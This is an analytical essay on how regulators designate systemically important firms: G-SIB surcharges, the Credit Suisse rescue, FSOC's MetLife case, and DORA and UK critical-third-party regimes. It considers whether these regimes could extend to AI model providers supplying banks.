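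The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients for the second method in 2015 so that a bank's score would depend only on its own conduct. Under the first method, a bank's score can rise even as the bank shrinks, if its competitors shrink faster. But fixed coefficients do not adjust for inflation or economic growth. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight American G-SIBs' scores rose by 18% in total under the second method and fell by 3% under the first.

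In March 2026 the Federal Reserve therefore proposed dividing most of the coefficients by 1.2. A bank with 360 points from the affected categories would then have 300. The coefficients would fall each year after that in line with average growth in the American economy, measured in current dollars. The surcharge would also rise in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so crossing a boundary would increase the capital required of the bank in the example by $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

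The banks disagreed about another proposed change, to the short-term funding score. At present the score is a bank's weighted short-term funding, divided by its risk-weighted assets and multiplied by 350. If two banks each have $200 billion of such funding, the one with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 70 points and the one with $500 billion scores 140. The proposal would remove the division, so both would score the same. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about this change while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it. They probably split this way because the first two have much larger risk-weighted assets, which lower their scores under the current formula.

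Federal Reserve staff expect the surcharge proposal to lower the G-SIBs' requirements for core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, by 3.8% (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, 2026). The average surcharge would drop from 2.7% to 2.3% (Jones Day, *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, 2026). Campbell, Flowers and colleagues argue that this only partly undoes the effect of economic growth, in a paper published by the large banks' trade group (*The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, 2026). The rule is not yet final, but on 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, testified that she expected it to be finished shortly (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

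The case for indexing seems sound over decades. If a bank and the economy both double in size, the bank's failure does about the same damage relative to the economy. The case is weaker over a few years, because the coefficients would fall fastest during a boom, when banks may be taking the most risk. The Federal Reserve proposes using a three-year average to smooth the adjustment, and would not raise the coefficients in a long recession.

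### Do lenders still expect rescues?

Large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, an increase of more than $1 trillion, according to Aiken and colleagues. They can therefore absorb larger losses, though designation is only one of several reforms behind the increase. It is harder to measure whether lenders still expect the state to rescue these banks, because no one can observe an implicit guarantee directly.

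Economists usually estimate the implicit subsidy to large banks from borrowing costs. If a large bank pays less interest than a small one that is equally likely to get into trouble, the difference may be the value of an expected rescue. The International Monetary Fund (2014), in *How Big Is the Implicit Subsidy for Banks Considered Too Important to Fail?*, combined several such methods. Its estimates of the benefit to systemically important banks in 2011 and 2012 ranged widely, reaching up to $70 billion a year in the United States and up to $300 billion in the euro area.

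*Large Bank Holding Companies* (US Government Accountability Office, 2014) compared the bond costs of large and small American banks using 42 statistical models. In all 42, the large banks borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more than small banks between 2011 and 2013, but in most of the models their advantage would return if credit risk rose to crisis levels. An implicit government guarantee is worth little to a lender while nobody expects the bank to fail, so borrowing costs in calm years are weak evidence of whether the guarantee still exists.

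In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu compare what American global systemically important banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman's bankruptcy, at times when the banks were about equally close to insolvency. The banks paid much more afterwards, so the economists infer that creditors had come to see a rescue as far less likely. The inference depends on their model of how close each bank was to insolvency, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules introduced after the crisis from the shock of Lehman's failure.

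The FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) relied largely on comparing systemically important banks with others before and after the reforms. It concluded that the reforms had made the banks more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits to society clearly exceeded the costs. It did not find that the reforms had reduced total lending. But the banks still had a funding advantage, and obstacles to resolution remained. The findings deserve some caution because the FSB was evaluating its own reforms and no G-SIB had yet failed under the new rules.

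Designating a bank as systemically important may strengthen the belief that governments will rescue it, which designation is meant to weaken. *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) examined how bank shares moved around announcements about the rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). News of the regulation lowered the value of the affected banks, as one would expect if the duties are costly, but publishing the banks' names partly offset the fall. The paper suggests that the list removed doubt about which banks governments considered too important to fail. The net effect was still negative, and share prices show only what investors believed at the time, but the finding suggests that publishing a list has a drawback that the duties must outweigh.

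Banks have also learned to manage their scores. Many indicators depend on a single date, so a bank can cut back on some activities in December and resume them in January. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, and that the banks with most to gain from a lower score reduced them more. This makes the banks look safer than they are for most of the year and can leave their customers short of services in late December. The Federal Reserve now proposes to use averages of daily or monthly figures for some indicators. A bank could then lower its score only by being smaller for much of the year, which is closer to the rule's purpose.

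Some activity may leave the listed banks permanently. Aiken and colleagues write that excessive requirements for traditional banking, such as making and servicing mortgages, may have sped up its move to nonbank firms. Total risk then falls by less than the risk measured at the banks. American regulators can also designate nonbank firms, but through a different procedure.

### Credit Suisse

The first real test came in March 2023 with Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, which had been on the list from the beginning. GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported that an earlier update had lowered the bank's capital requirement. By 2022 it was in the lowest bucket. Its footprint had shrunk without any improvement in its management, and in 2021 it lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed. The score measures only the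 damage a bank's failure would cause, so it could not reflect the growing likelihood that Credit Suisse would fail.

Customers pulled their money out of Credit Suisse even though it had not run out of capital. They withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022, yet at the end of that year the bank's core capital was 14.1% of its risk-weighted assets, comfortably above the requirement. Customers began to leave again in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed in California. A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods, so it can fail within days if enough customers want their money at once, even when its assets are worth more than its debts.

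On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, its smaller rival, for 3 billion francs, less than half Credit Suisse's stock-market value two days earlier. The Swiss National Bank offered up to 200 billion francs in additional emergency loans, half of them guaranteed by the government. The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS bore the first 5 billion. The regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, while the bank's shareholders received the purchase price. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling the bonds had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

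The state therefore stepped in, though on harsher terms than in 2008. Shareholders lost most of their investment, some bondholders lost everything, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee that August without having used it. The authorities had a resolution plan but did not carry it out. The FSB's review, *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), concluded that the plan would have been a workable alternative. The plan would have imposed losses on many more bondholders and left a recapitalised Credit Suisse in business.

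Defenders of the regime can point out that the authorities preferred a sale but had the plan as a second option. A sceptic would reply that no government is likely to try an untested procedure on a global bank during a panic, so a sale or a guarantee will always look safer. This matters because a resolution plan weakens the implicit guarantee only if lenders believe that someone will use it. One case cannot settle the question, but the sceptic's argument is stronger for now.

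The sale also made Switzerland more dependent on a single bank. UBS was in the lowest bucket before the takeover and is now in the second, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese account of the latest list.

### What carries over to AI

A regulator could score AI providers much like banks, by their share of use in hospitals, payment systems or government offices. It would first need the data. Large American banks report their structure, activities and funding every quarter on a standard form, but no comparable form exists for AI providers. The regulator would also need to rethink how much weight each category gets. Substitutability is probably the most important category for an AI hub, since even a widely used model is not much of a hub if customers can replace it in an afternoon. Yet the Basel score caps this category, and the second American method leaves it out.

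The two American methods also show why any threshold for AI is hard to set. A fixed figure, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, resembles the fixed coefficients, because more models cross it every year as computing becomes cheaper. A relative measure has the opposite fault. If every provider's customers came to depend on it twice as heavily, no provider's share would change, although an outage at any of them would do twice the damage. Indexing the threshold to the economy is a tolerable compromise for banks, which have grown roughly in step with it, but AI use does not steadily track any comparable measure.

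AI regulators could not work at the Basel Committee's pace. BNP Paribas's higher capital buffer takes effect two years after the date of the data behind it, and an AI provider may release several generations of models in that time. Averages over the year would be worth copying from the start, because a provider measured on a single date could move customers or delay a release around that date.

Resolution planning for banks would partly work for AI firms. A provider could plan how to keep its models running through a bankruptcy and list the contracts, staff and computing capacity this would require. This would address the financial exposure created by Anthropic's long computing contracts, whether or not the state would rescue such a firm. A weekend sale to a competitor, like that of Credit Suisse to UBS, would be less useful than it is for banks. Deposits keep their value when they move to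 another bank, but a hospital that has tested its procedures on one model cannot assume that they work on another.

Capital requirements carry over least from banks to AI providers because, as Nagaraj and Lee argued, money cannot undo an irreversible act, such as a wrong dose of medicine or an election swung by forged recordings. Capital could still keep an AI provider's service running after a bad year, pay compensation to people its model had injured, and give its owners more to lose from carelessness. But the duties on an AI hub have to focus more on preventing harm, through testing, limits on what the system may do, and the means to shut it off.

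## American designation of insurers and other non-banks

The largest American banks face stricter rules automatically, because a bank's size is a rough guide to the damage its failure would do. Size is a poorer guide for other financial companies. An insurer may be much less dangerous than an investment bank with the same assets, since its customers can rarely all demand their money at once. Yet non-banks were at the centre of the 2008 crisis, among them Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, which the government rescued a day after Lehman's bankruptcy. As a compromise, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to let a council of regulators pick out individual non-banks for stricter regulation, rather than regulating every large one like a bank.

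### Section 113

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has ten voting members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). They are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an insurance expert whom the President appoints. Under section 113 of the Act, a designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members then serving, or seven if there are no vacancies. The Treasury Secretary must vote for it, so one member of the President's cabinet can block any designation.

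The Council can designate a company under either of two standards in the Act. Under the distress standard, it must find that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. Under the activities standard, it must find that the nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could pose such a threat, even if the company is healthy. The Council must consider ten listed factors, such as the company's borrowing, its links to other large financial firms and its reliance on short-term funding. It must also consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate, a phrase that later mattered in court.

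Only financial companies can be designated. At least 85% of a company's revenue must come from financial activities, or at least 85% of its assets must relate to them. An AI provider such as Anthropic would fail both tests, however many banks relied on its models.

The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company and must set capital, liquidity and other standards for it, much as it does for large banks. The company can argue its case at a hearing before the final vote and has 30 days afterwards to challenge the designation in court. A judge may cancel the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the Council ignored something relevant or failed to give a rational explanation. The Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

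### The four companies

The Council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added the insurer Prudential that September and another insurer, MetLife, in December 2014. By the end of October 2018, none of the four was still designated.

GE Capital got its designation removed by selling $272 billion of assets, cutting its short-term funding by 86% and reorganising its corporate structure. General Electric may also have had commercial reasons to leave lending, so these changes should not be attributed to designation alone.

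The other two releases are harder to judge. AIG had shrunk between its designation and its release, but Prudential's assets had grown. A company can grow and still become safer, for instance by borrowing for longer periods. The Council published 66 pages of reasons for releasing Prudential, but the Congressional Research Service found that much of the evidence was either redacted or counted against release. A new administration had taken office between the two decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the release reflected a change in Prudential or only a change in the Council's members.

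The Federal Reserve struggled to adapt rules written for banks to insurers, and it never finalised the enhanced standards for the three designated insurers. The Congressional Research Service writes that it never finalised them for any of the four designated companies, but that seems slightly too strong, because the court opinion in MetLife's case cites a July 2015 order that applied such standards to GE Capital. Designation brought the insurers only supervision and the prospect of stricter rules, so their history provides little evidence of whether those rules would have worked.

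### MetLife goes to court

MetLife learned in July 2013 that it had reached the last stage of the Council's review, after the Council had carried out the first two stages without telling it. Over the following year, MetLife's representatives met the Council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The Council then voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife, relying only on the distress standard. It argued that distress at MetLife could spread through exposure (losses to its creditors and trading partners) and asset liquidation (hurried sales that would lower the value of similar assets held by other firms).

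On 30 March 2016 a federal district judge in Washington cancelled MetLife's designation. Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rejected the company's claim that its large foreign business made it ineligible, but found three faults in the Council's reasoning.

One of Judge Collyer's reasons for rescinding MetLife's designation was that the Council had not assessed how vulnerable the company was to distress. In 2012 the Council had published guidance that grouped the statutory factors into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability to judge how much damage a company's distress would do, and leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to judge how vulnerable the company was to distress. With MetLife, the Council used all six to judge the damage. Macey (2015) had made a similar complaint to a House committee four months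 before the ruling, arguing that risk is by definition about probability and that the Council had refused to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely. Collyer objected more narrowly that the Council had departed from its guidance while insisting that it had changed nothing. An agency may change its policy, but it must admit the change and give good reasons.

The Council had also failed to show how much damage would follow. Under its own guidance, a threat to financial stability had to be severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. The Council noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one kind of security backed by MetLife and "could sustain losses", but it did not estimate those losses or explain how they would harm the economy.

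The Council also would not subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its figures. If MetLife owed a lender $100 million and the lender held $90 million of collateral, the Council counted an exposure of $100 million, though the lender would lose only $10 million if the collateral kept its value. The Council replied that lenders would sell the collateral and drive down prices. That danger is real, but it is a reason to worry about asset liquidation rather than to overstate exposure, and the Council had not quantified either.

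Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". The Dodd-Frank Act also uses the word "appropriate", but applies it only to risk-related factors. Collyer reasoned that cost could be one of these factors, because billions of dollars in new costs might make MetLife more likely to get into financial trouble, an argument the Council had never answered.

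### What a designator can learn from the ruling

The requirement of consistent reasoning is the broadest, because it applies to American agencies generally. An agency that published criteria for designating AI providers would have to follow them or openly replace them. This could be awkward in a field where criteria may be out of date within a year, but the ruling allows frequent changes as long as the agency acknowledges them.

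The requirement to assess the likelihood of distress is narrower, since Collyer found it in the Council's guidance and not in the Act. A different designator could avoid it by never promising such an assessment. The score for global banks, for example, measures only the damage a failure would do. But likelihood is hard to ignore if the designator also has to weigh costs. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $200 billion, and supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $100 million a year. If the chance of failure is 1 in 500 each year, supervision prevents an expected loss of $200 million a year, twice what it costs. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, it prevents only $20 million a year, a fifth of what it costs.

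Nobody can reliably distinguish those two probabilities for a company that has never failed. The Council had told MetLife that the company's reading of the law would set a "falsely precise" threshold, and the Council was at least partly right about that. Giving a range of estimates would be more honest than giving a single figure or none.

The ruling on costs is the most open to dispute. "Risk-related factors" is a narrower phrase than "appropriate and necessary", and a higher court might have read it differently. The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the appeal before it was decided. The Council had designated MetLife before the Federal Reserve wrote the standards for insurers, so nobody could say what designation would cost. A legislature or regulator can avoid this problem by settling the duties before it names the firms.

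Collyer also remarked that the Council's evidence, mostly about interconnectedness, would have suited the activities standard, which the Council had not invoked. A standard of that kind would be the natural choice for an AI hub, because a provider can spread faulty answers through a thousand firms while remaining highly profitable.

### The guidance since 2019

The Council has kept its basic procedural rules but repeatedly replaced the guidance that explains how it will use its power. In December 2019, during the first Trump administration, it adopted an activities-based approach. It would look for risky products and practices across the market, ask existing regulators to deal with them, and consider designating a company only if that failed. In November 2023, under President Biden, it removed this order of priority along with the tests of cost and likelihood. On 25 March 2026, it proposed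 to bring them back in a vote that the U.S. Treasury described as unanimous.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity rules first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress assessed? | Yes, as the court read it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costs and benefits weighed? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

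The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 30 March, with comments due by 14 May. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's 15 July meeting records a briefing on the comments and a plan to keep working on the text. At the next reported meeting, on 29 September, the Council voted only on its budget and the previous meeting's minutes, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The 2023 guidance therefore appears to remain in force.

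CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) connects the proposed tests of cost and likelihood with the MetLife ruling. The Council would quantify costs and benefits where it reasonably could, using ranges if necessary. It would count costs to the wider economy, such as more expensive credit, as well as costs to the company. To judge likelihood, it would assess how the company would fare in a period of general financial stress and a weak economy. It would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely. This seems a sensible way to avoid false precision, because the Council would judge whether the company could withstand a crisis without having to predict when one will come.

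Other parts of the proposal go beyond the 2019 version. The Council could write to a regulator about a risk and ask it to explain, by a set date, what it planned to do. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the proposal also includes an "off-ramp". Before designating a company, the Council would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and allow time for them. GE Capital had to work out for itself how to get off the list, so clearer directions might encourage other companies to follow its example. But the delay would also give a company that was growing riskier more time to continue.

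A more questionable change would have the Council consider whether burdensome regulation was endangering financial stability by slowing economic growth. Slow growth can weaken banks and borrowers, but it is a different problem from a panic. If the Council treats both as threats to stability, it can cite stability to argue either for supervising a company or for leaving it alone.

Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the proposal would make the path to designation longer and narrower. Three advocacy groups object to the proposal for that reason in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*. Their concern is reasonable, but the guidance was probably not the main obstacle to designation. The 2023 version removed the main hurdles, yet there is no public record of the Council starting to review any company since 2014. However, the Council adopted that version when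 the Biden administration had only 14 months left, and the original designations took longer than that to begin.

A bill before Congress, H.R. 3682, would require the Council, before designating a company, to consider whether any other action could reduce the risk. A later Treasury Secretary could not undo that requirement by issuing new guidance.

### Regulating entities or activities

The alternation reflects a disagreement about where financial danger comes from. An entity-based rule covers everything a particular company does, while an activity-based rule covers a practice, such as trading derivatives, no matter who engages in it.

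*Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz 2019) is the main defence of the entity approach. It argues that a company's danger to the financial system depends on how its activities and its risk management fit together, so activities that look tolerable separately may be dangerous in combination. For example, an insurer might lend out its bonds for cash, invest the cash in mortgages, and also sell other firms protection against mortgage losses. If house prices fell, the borrowers of the bonds would want their cash back, the mortgages would be hard to sell, and the buyers of protection would demand payment, all at the same time. A regulator of any one of these activities might see nothing alarming. AIG had much the same combination in 2008, which supports the paper's argument.

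History also supports their argument about divided authority. The Council can put a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but it can only recommend that another agency regulate an activity, and that agency may refuse or lack the power. The Council used its formal procedure for such recommendations only once in 15 years. Almost no activity-based rules against systemic risk have followed since it announced in 2019 that it would prioritize them.

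Even a correct warning may achieve little. The Council's 2022 annual report included a text box about the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. Regulators took no public action, and the following spring the United States had three of its four largest bank failures, in which rising rates played a large part. The proposed letters to regulators would make such a warning harder to ignore, but would not oblige anyone to act on it.

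Critics of designation reply that it misses risks spread over many companies, none of them large enough to stand out. Money market funds, for example, hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at any time. If 200 funds with $10 billion each hold similar debt, and frightened investors withdraw a tenth of their money, the funds together have to find $200 billion. Designating the largest fund would barely help. Kress and colleagues accept this point. They describe activity-based rules as uniquely able to deal with risks that are correlated across firms, and want them used alongside designation. The comparable problem in AI is partly easier, because three hundred lenders that all make the same mistake by using one model at least have a common supplier.

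The Council made its one formal recommendation in 2012, on money market funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, adopted milder reforms than the Council had suggested. The Commission's chair had reportedly asked for the recommendation because most of the other commissioners would not vote for reform. The episode supports the critics' view of what kind of rule was needed, but also the defenders' view that such a rule is hard to obtain from a divided set of agencies.

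The critics also argue that singling out firms distorts competition. A designated insurer must bear costs that its rivals avoid, and may have to raise its prices or leave some markets. Because the standards for insurers never took effect, there is little evidence of how large this effect would have been. But the complaint was politically powerful. Three of the four designees were insurers, although insurance had traditionally been regulated by the states rather than the federal government. The Council designated no securities firm, and industry and the Securities and Exchange Commission reportedly blocked an attempt to consider asset managers. The Congressional Research Service suggests that four companies were too few for the regime to survive, since each could plausibly say that it had been unfairly chosen.

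The pattern also appears outside the United States. The Financial Stability Board still publishes its yearly list of banks, but it stopped updating a parallel list of insurers in 2017 while it worked on an activity-based approach.

In 2012 the Council made another kind of designation under the Dodd-Frank Act, covering eight financial market utilities, which process payments and settle trades for the rest of the financial system. All eight are still designated. Unlike MetLife, they kept their existing regulators, and their extra duties concern managing risks they already handled. They also gained benefits, including accounts at the Federal Reserve and access to its emergency loans. These benefits make the designation easier to accept, but the right to borrow from the central bank may also encourage the belief that the state will not let a utility fail.

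## Technology suppliers to banks in the EU and UK

The eight utilities that the American council designated in 2012 are financial companies, but banks also depend on firms outside finance. A bank may keep its customer records on Amazon's computers, take market prices from Bloomberg and send payments through rented software. Supervisors traditionally dealt with these suppliers through the banks, which had to check a supplier before signing a contract, monitor the service and plan for a failure. Banks in the EU and Britain must still do this, but supervisors in both places have begun to oversee the most important suppliers directly.

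A bank can manage its own contract but cannot see how many other banks have signed a similar one, and if they all fail together, it bears little of the resulting harm. Suppose 20 banks can choose between two cloud suppliers, which rent out computing over the internet. The larger supplier has a 10% chance each year of an outage that stops a bank's payments for a day, and the smaller has a 20% chance. An outage costs each bank using that supplier £5 million, so each bank saves an expected £0.5 million a year by choosing the larger one.

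Most people can still pay from another account when one bank is down, but when all 20 are down, shops cannot trade and the public loses a further £500 million, or an expected £50 million a year. If ten banks moved to the smaller supplier, they would lose £5 million a year between them, and the public would avoid nearly all of that £50 million, as long as ten working banks were enough to keep shops open. But a bank that moved alone would lose £0.5 million a year and barely reduce the public's expected loss, because the other 19 would still fail together.

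Third parties caused a third of technology failures at EU financial firms, according to the first annual report under the EU's new rules, which Walker (2026) covered in June in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. That figure doesn't show how many of the failures hit several firms at once, which is the danger that justifies designation.

### Designation under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It governs how financial firms manage technology risk, report incidents, test their systems and deal with technology suppliers. It also allows the three European Supervisory Authorities to designate suppliers as critical. One covers banking, another insurance and pensions, and the third, ESMA, securities markets.

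ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the agencies drew up their first list. They began by collecting the registers of information and communication technology (ICT) contracts that every financial firm must keep. From these, they could work out how many firms relied on each supplier.

Next, they assessed the suppliers together with national supervisors. They considered a supplier's systemic importance, its role in supporting firms' "critical or important functions", and how easily firms could replace it. A function is critical or important if its disruption would seriously damage a firm's finances, its services or its ability to obey the law. Suppose 500 banks use the same video-calling service and 40 use the same software to settle trades. The settlement software is more likely to be designated despite having fewer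 customers, because a bank can hold its meetings by telephone for a day. This is especially so if moving to rival settlement software would take a year.

The agencies then notified the suppliers they considered critical. Each supplier could object in a reasoned statement before the agencies made a final decision. On 18 November 2025 the agencies published a list of 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA calls for a yearly update, but in early December 2026 Business Quarter still treated the 2025 list as current.

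### What the overseer can do

One of the three agencies acts as lead overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, and DORA allows fines in some circumstances. Designated suppliers face no capital requirement like the one for large banks. ESMA describes the aim as checking that a supplier's risk management and governance are good enough to keep its services to financial firms resilient.

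A supplier may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. If the remaining risk is serious, a bank's own supervisor can, as a last resort, make the bank suspend or end its use of the service. This threat is least credible against the most important suppliers, because the agencies chose them partly for being hard to replace.

Distance may also limit oversight. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The engineers who could prevent an outage may work for an American parent company.

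Banks remain responsible for their contracts, continuity plans and incident handling. DORA also doesn't require them to use several suppliers. In the example above, oversight that halved the larger supplier's chance of an outage would save the public an expected £25 million a year. But all 20 banks would still use that supplier, and would have even more reason to because it would be more reliable.

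### The British regime

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as "critical third parties". The regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to designated suppliers, and the first four designations did not take effect until 13 July 2026. These cover British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. International Adviser quotes Nikhil Rathi, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), as warning that a single failure can spread across the financial system when thousands of firms share the same providers.

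On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to the UK's critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the number of critical third parties to stay small, although the law sets no maximum. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees them jointly with the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

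The Treasury designates a company, but the regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. For BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, the relevant service is presumably Aladdin, the investment-management software that it sells to other institutions and that its spokeswoman mentioned in her response. Britain has not designated BlackRock for the money it manages, and American regulators never designated any asset managers. The British regulators would have reason to step in if a fault in Aladdin left dozens of pension funds unable to see what they owned, but not if BlackRock's own funds performed badly.

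This narrow scope keeps the burden on suppliers low and should make designation easier to accept than it was for MetLife. It also requires regulators to know which services matter, and a service that seems minor may support an important one. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs on several cloud providers at once so that it can keep working if one fails. A regulator who looked only at a bank's contract with Form3 would miss those providers.

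| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| First designations | 18 November 2025 | 13 July 2026 |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| What overseers examine | Management of technology risk behind services to financial firms | Resilience of specific systemic services |
| Who manages the risk in a bank's own contract | The bank | The bank |
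| Specialist AI developers on the list | None | None |

EU and UK regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing these suppliers. Cooperation makes sense because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists, and an outage at any of them could affect banks in London and Frankfurt at the same time.

Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that specialises in AI models. However, Google and Microsoft develop their own models, and both they and Amazon sell access to Anthropic's. An overseer examining Amazon's cloud could therefore ask whether the service that delivers Claude to banks is reliable, but it could not use Amazon's designation to inspect Anthropic.

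### How much AI financial firms buy

The best evidence on British firms' dependence on outside suppliers is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included questions about AI agents. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The share across all systems was 39%.

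Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that firms rated only about 7% of their systems highly material, compared with 16% two years earlier. Highly material systems from third parties therefore fell from nearly 6% of all systems to less than 4% in 2026. But the total number of highly material systems rose, and third parties supplied a larger share of them. The number from third parties must therefore have grown by more than half, so the lower percentage is not a sign of falling dependence. Some of this growth may come from changes in who answered the survey, and the regulators caution against direct comparisons between years.

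Only 24% of firms reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for their own. 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and on contracts, and about half reported trouble overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. These answers support the case for direct oversight of suppliers, because an overseer with inspection powers could learn things that a supplier might not tell an individual customer.

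The survey is weaker evidence that finance depends on a few model developers. The 53% covers every outside supplier, from OpenAI to a small company that sells fraud-detection software. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest providers' share was 73% for cloud but only 44% for models, though the market has changed a great deal since.

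In the 2026 survey, 40% of firms rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be one within three years.

### Pressure to include AI developers

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the Treasury Committee, a group of members of Parliament who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this description in her reply to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She pointed to the Bank's work on the concentration of third-party model providers, among other things.

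The committee was more critical of the Treasury, which would not commit to bringing major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of 2026. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the regime's powers were "sitting unused", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Treasury designated the four cloud companies three months later, but it has not designated an AI developer.

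The argument took place just after Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". In an August 2026 letter, he warned the G20 group of large economies that "risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

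Bailey's warnings are a good argument for international cooperation but a weaker one for designating AI developers as suppliers to banks. A criminal can use a model to attack a bank that has never bought it. Rules about keeping a service running would do little to prevent such an attack, and might help keep the model available to the attacker. Limits on who can use the most dangerous capabilities would be more relevant.

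The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are deepening the connections between financial firms. Only the second warning bears directly on supplier designation.

European officials have gone further in public than the British Treasury. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, they indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet DORA's criteria in future. Business Quarter reports that Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in entering the framework. He gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) describes the remarks as a signal that DORA could eventually reach these companies,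 which is well short of a decision.

A developer that sells to hundreds of banks might welcome another supervisor. It has to answer similar questions from each bank, and might hope that an official review would shorten some of those conversations. It could also use its designation to reassure cautious customers.

### Would a model provider qualify?

A provider such as Anthropic probably comes closest to meeting the criterion of systemic importance, because it has a very large number of business customers and banks are among the heavier users of AI. The authorities would need to know how many EU financial firms rely on Claude and how important those firms are to the financial system. They could not work this out from Anthropic's total customer numbers.

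The registers of contracts may also fail to show how many banks rely on an AI model. Many of Anthropic's customers reach Claude through a cloud company or inside an integrator's software. If 100 banks rely on Claude but 60 get it through another company, a count of direct contracts would include only 40. DORA requires the authorities to consider indirect reliance too, but they can do this well only if banks identify and record their suppliers' suppliers.

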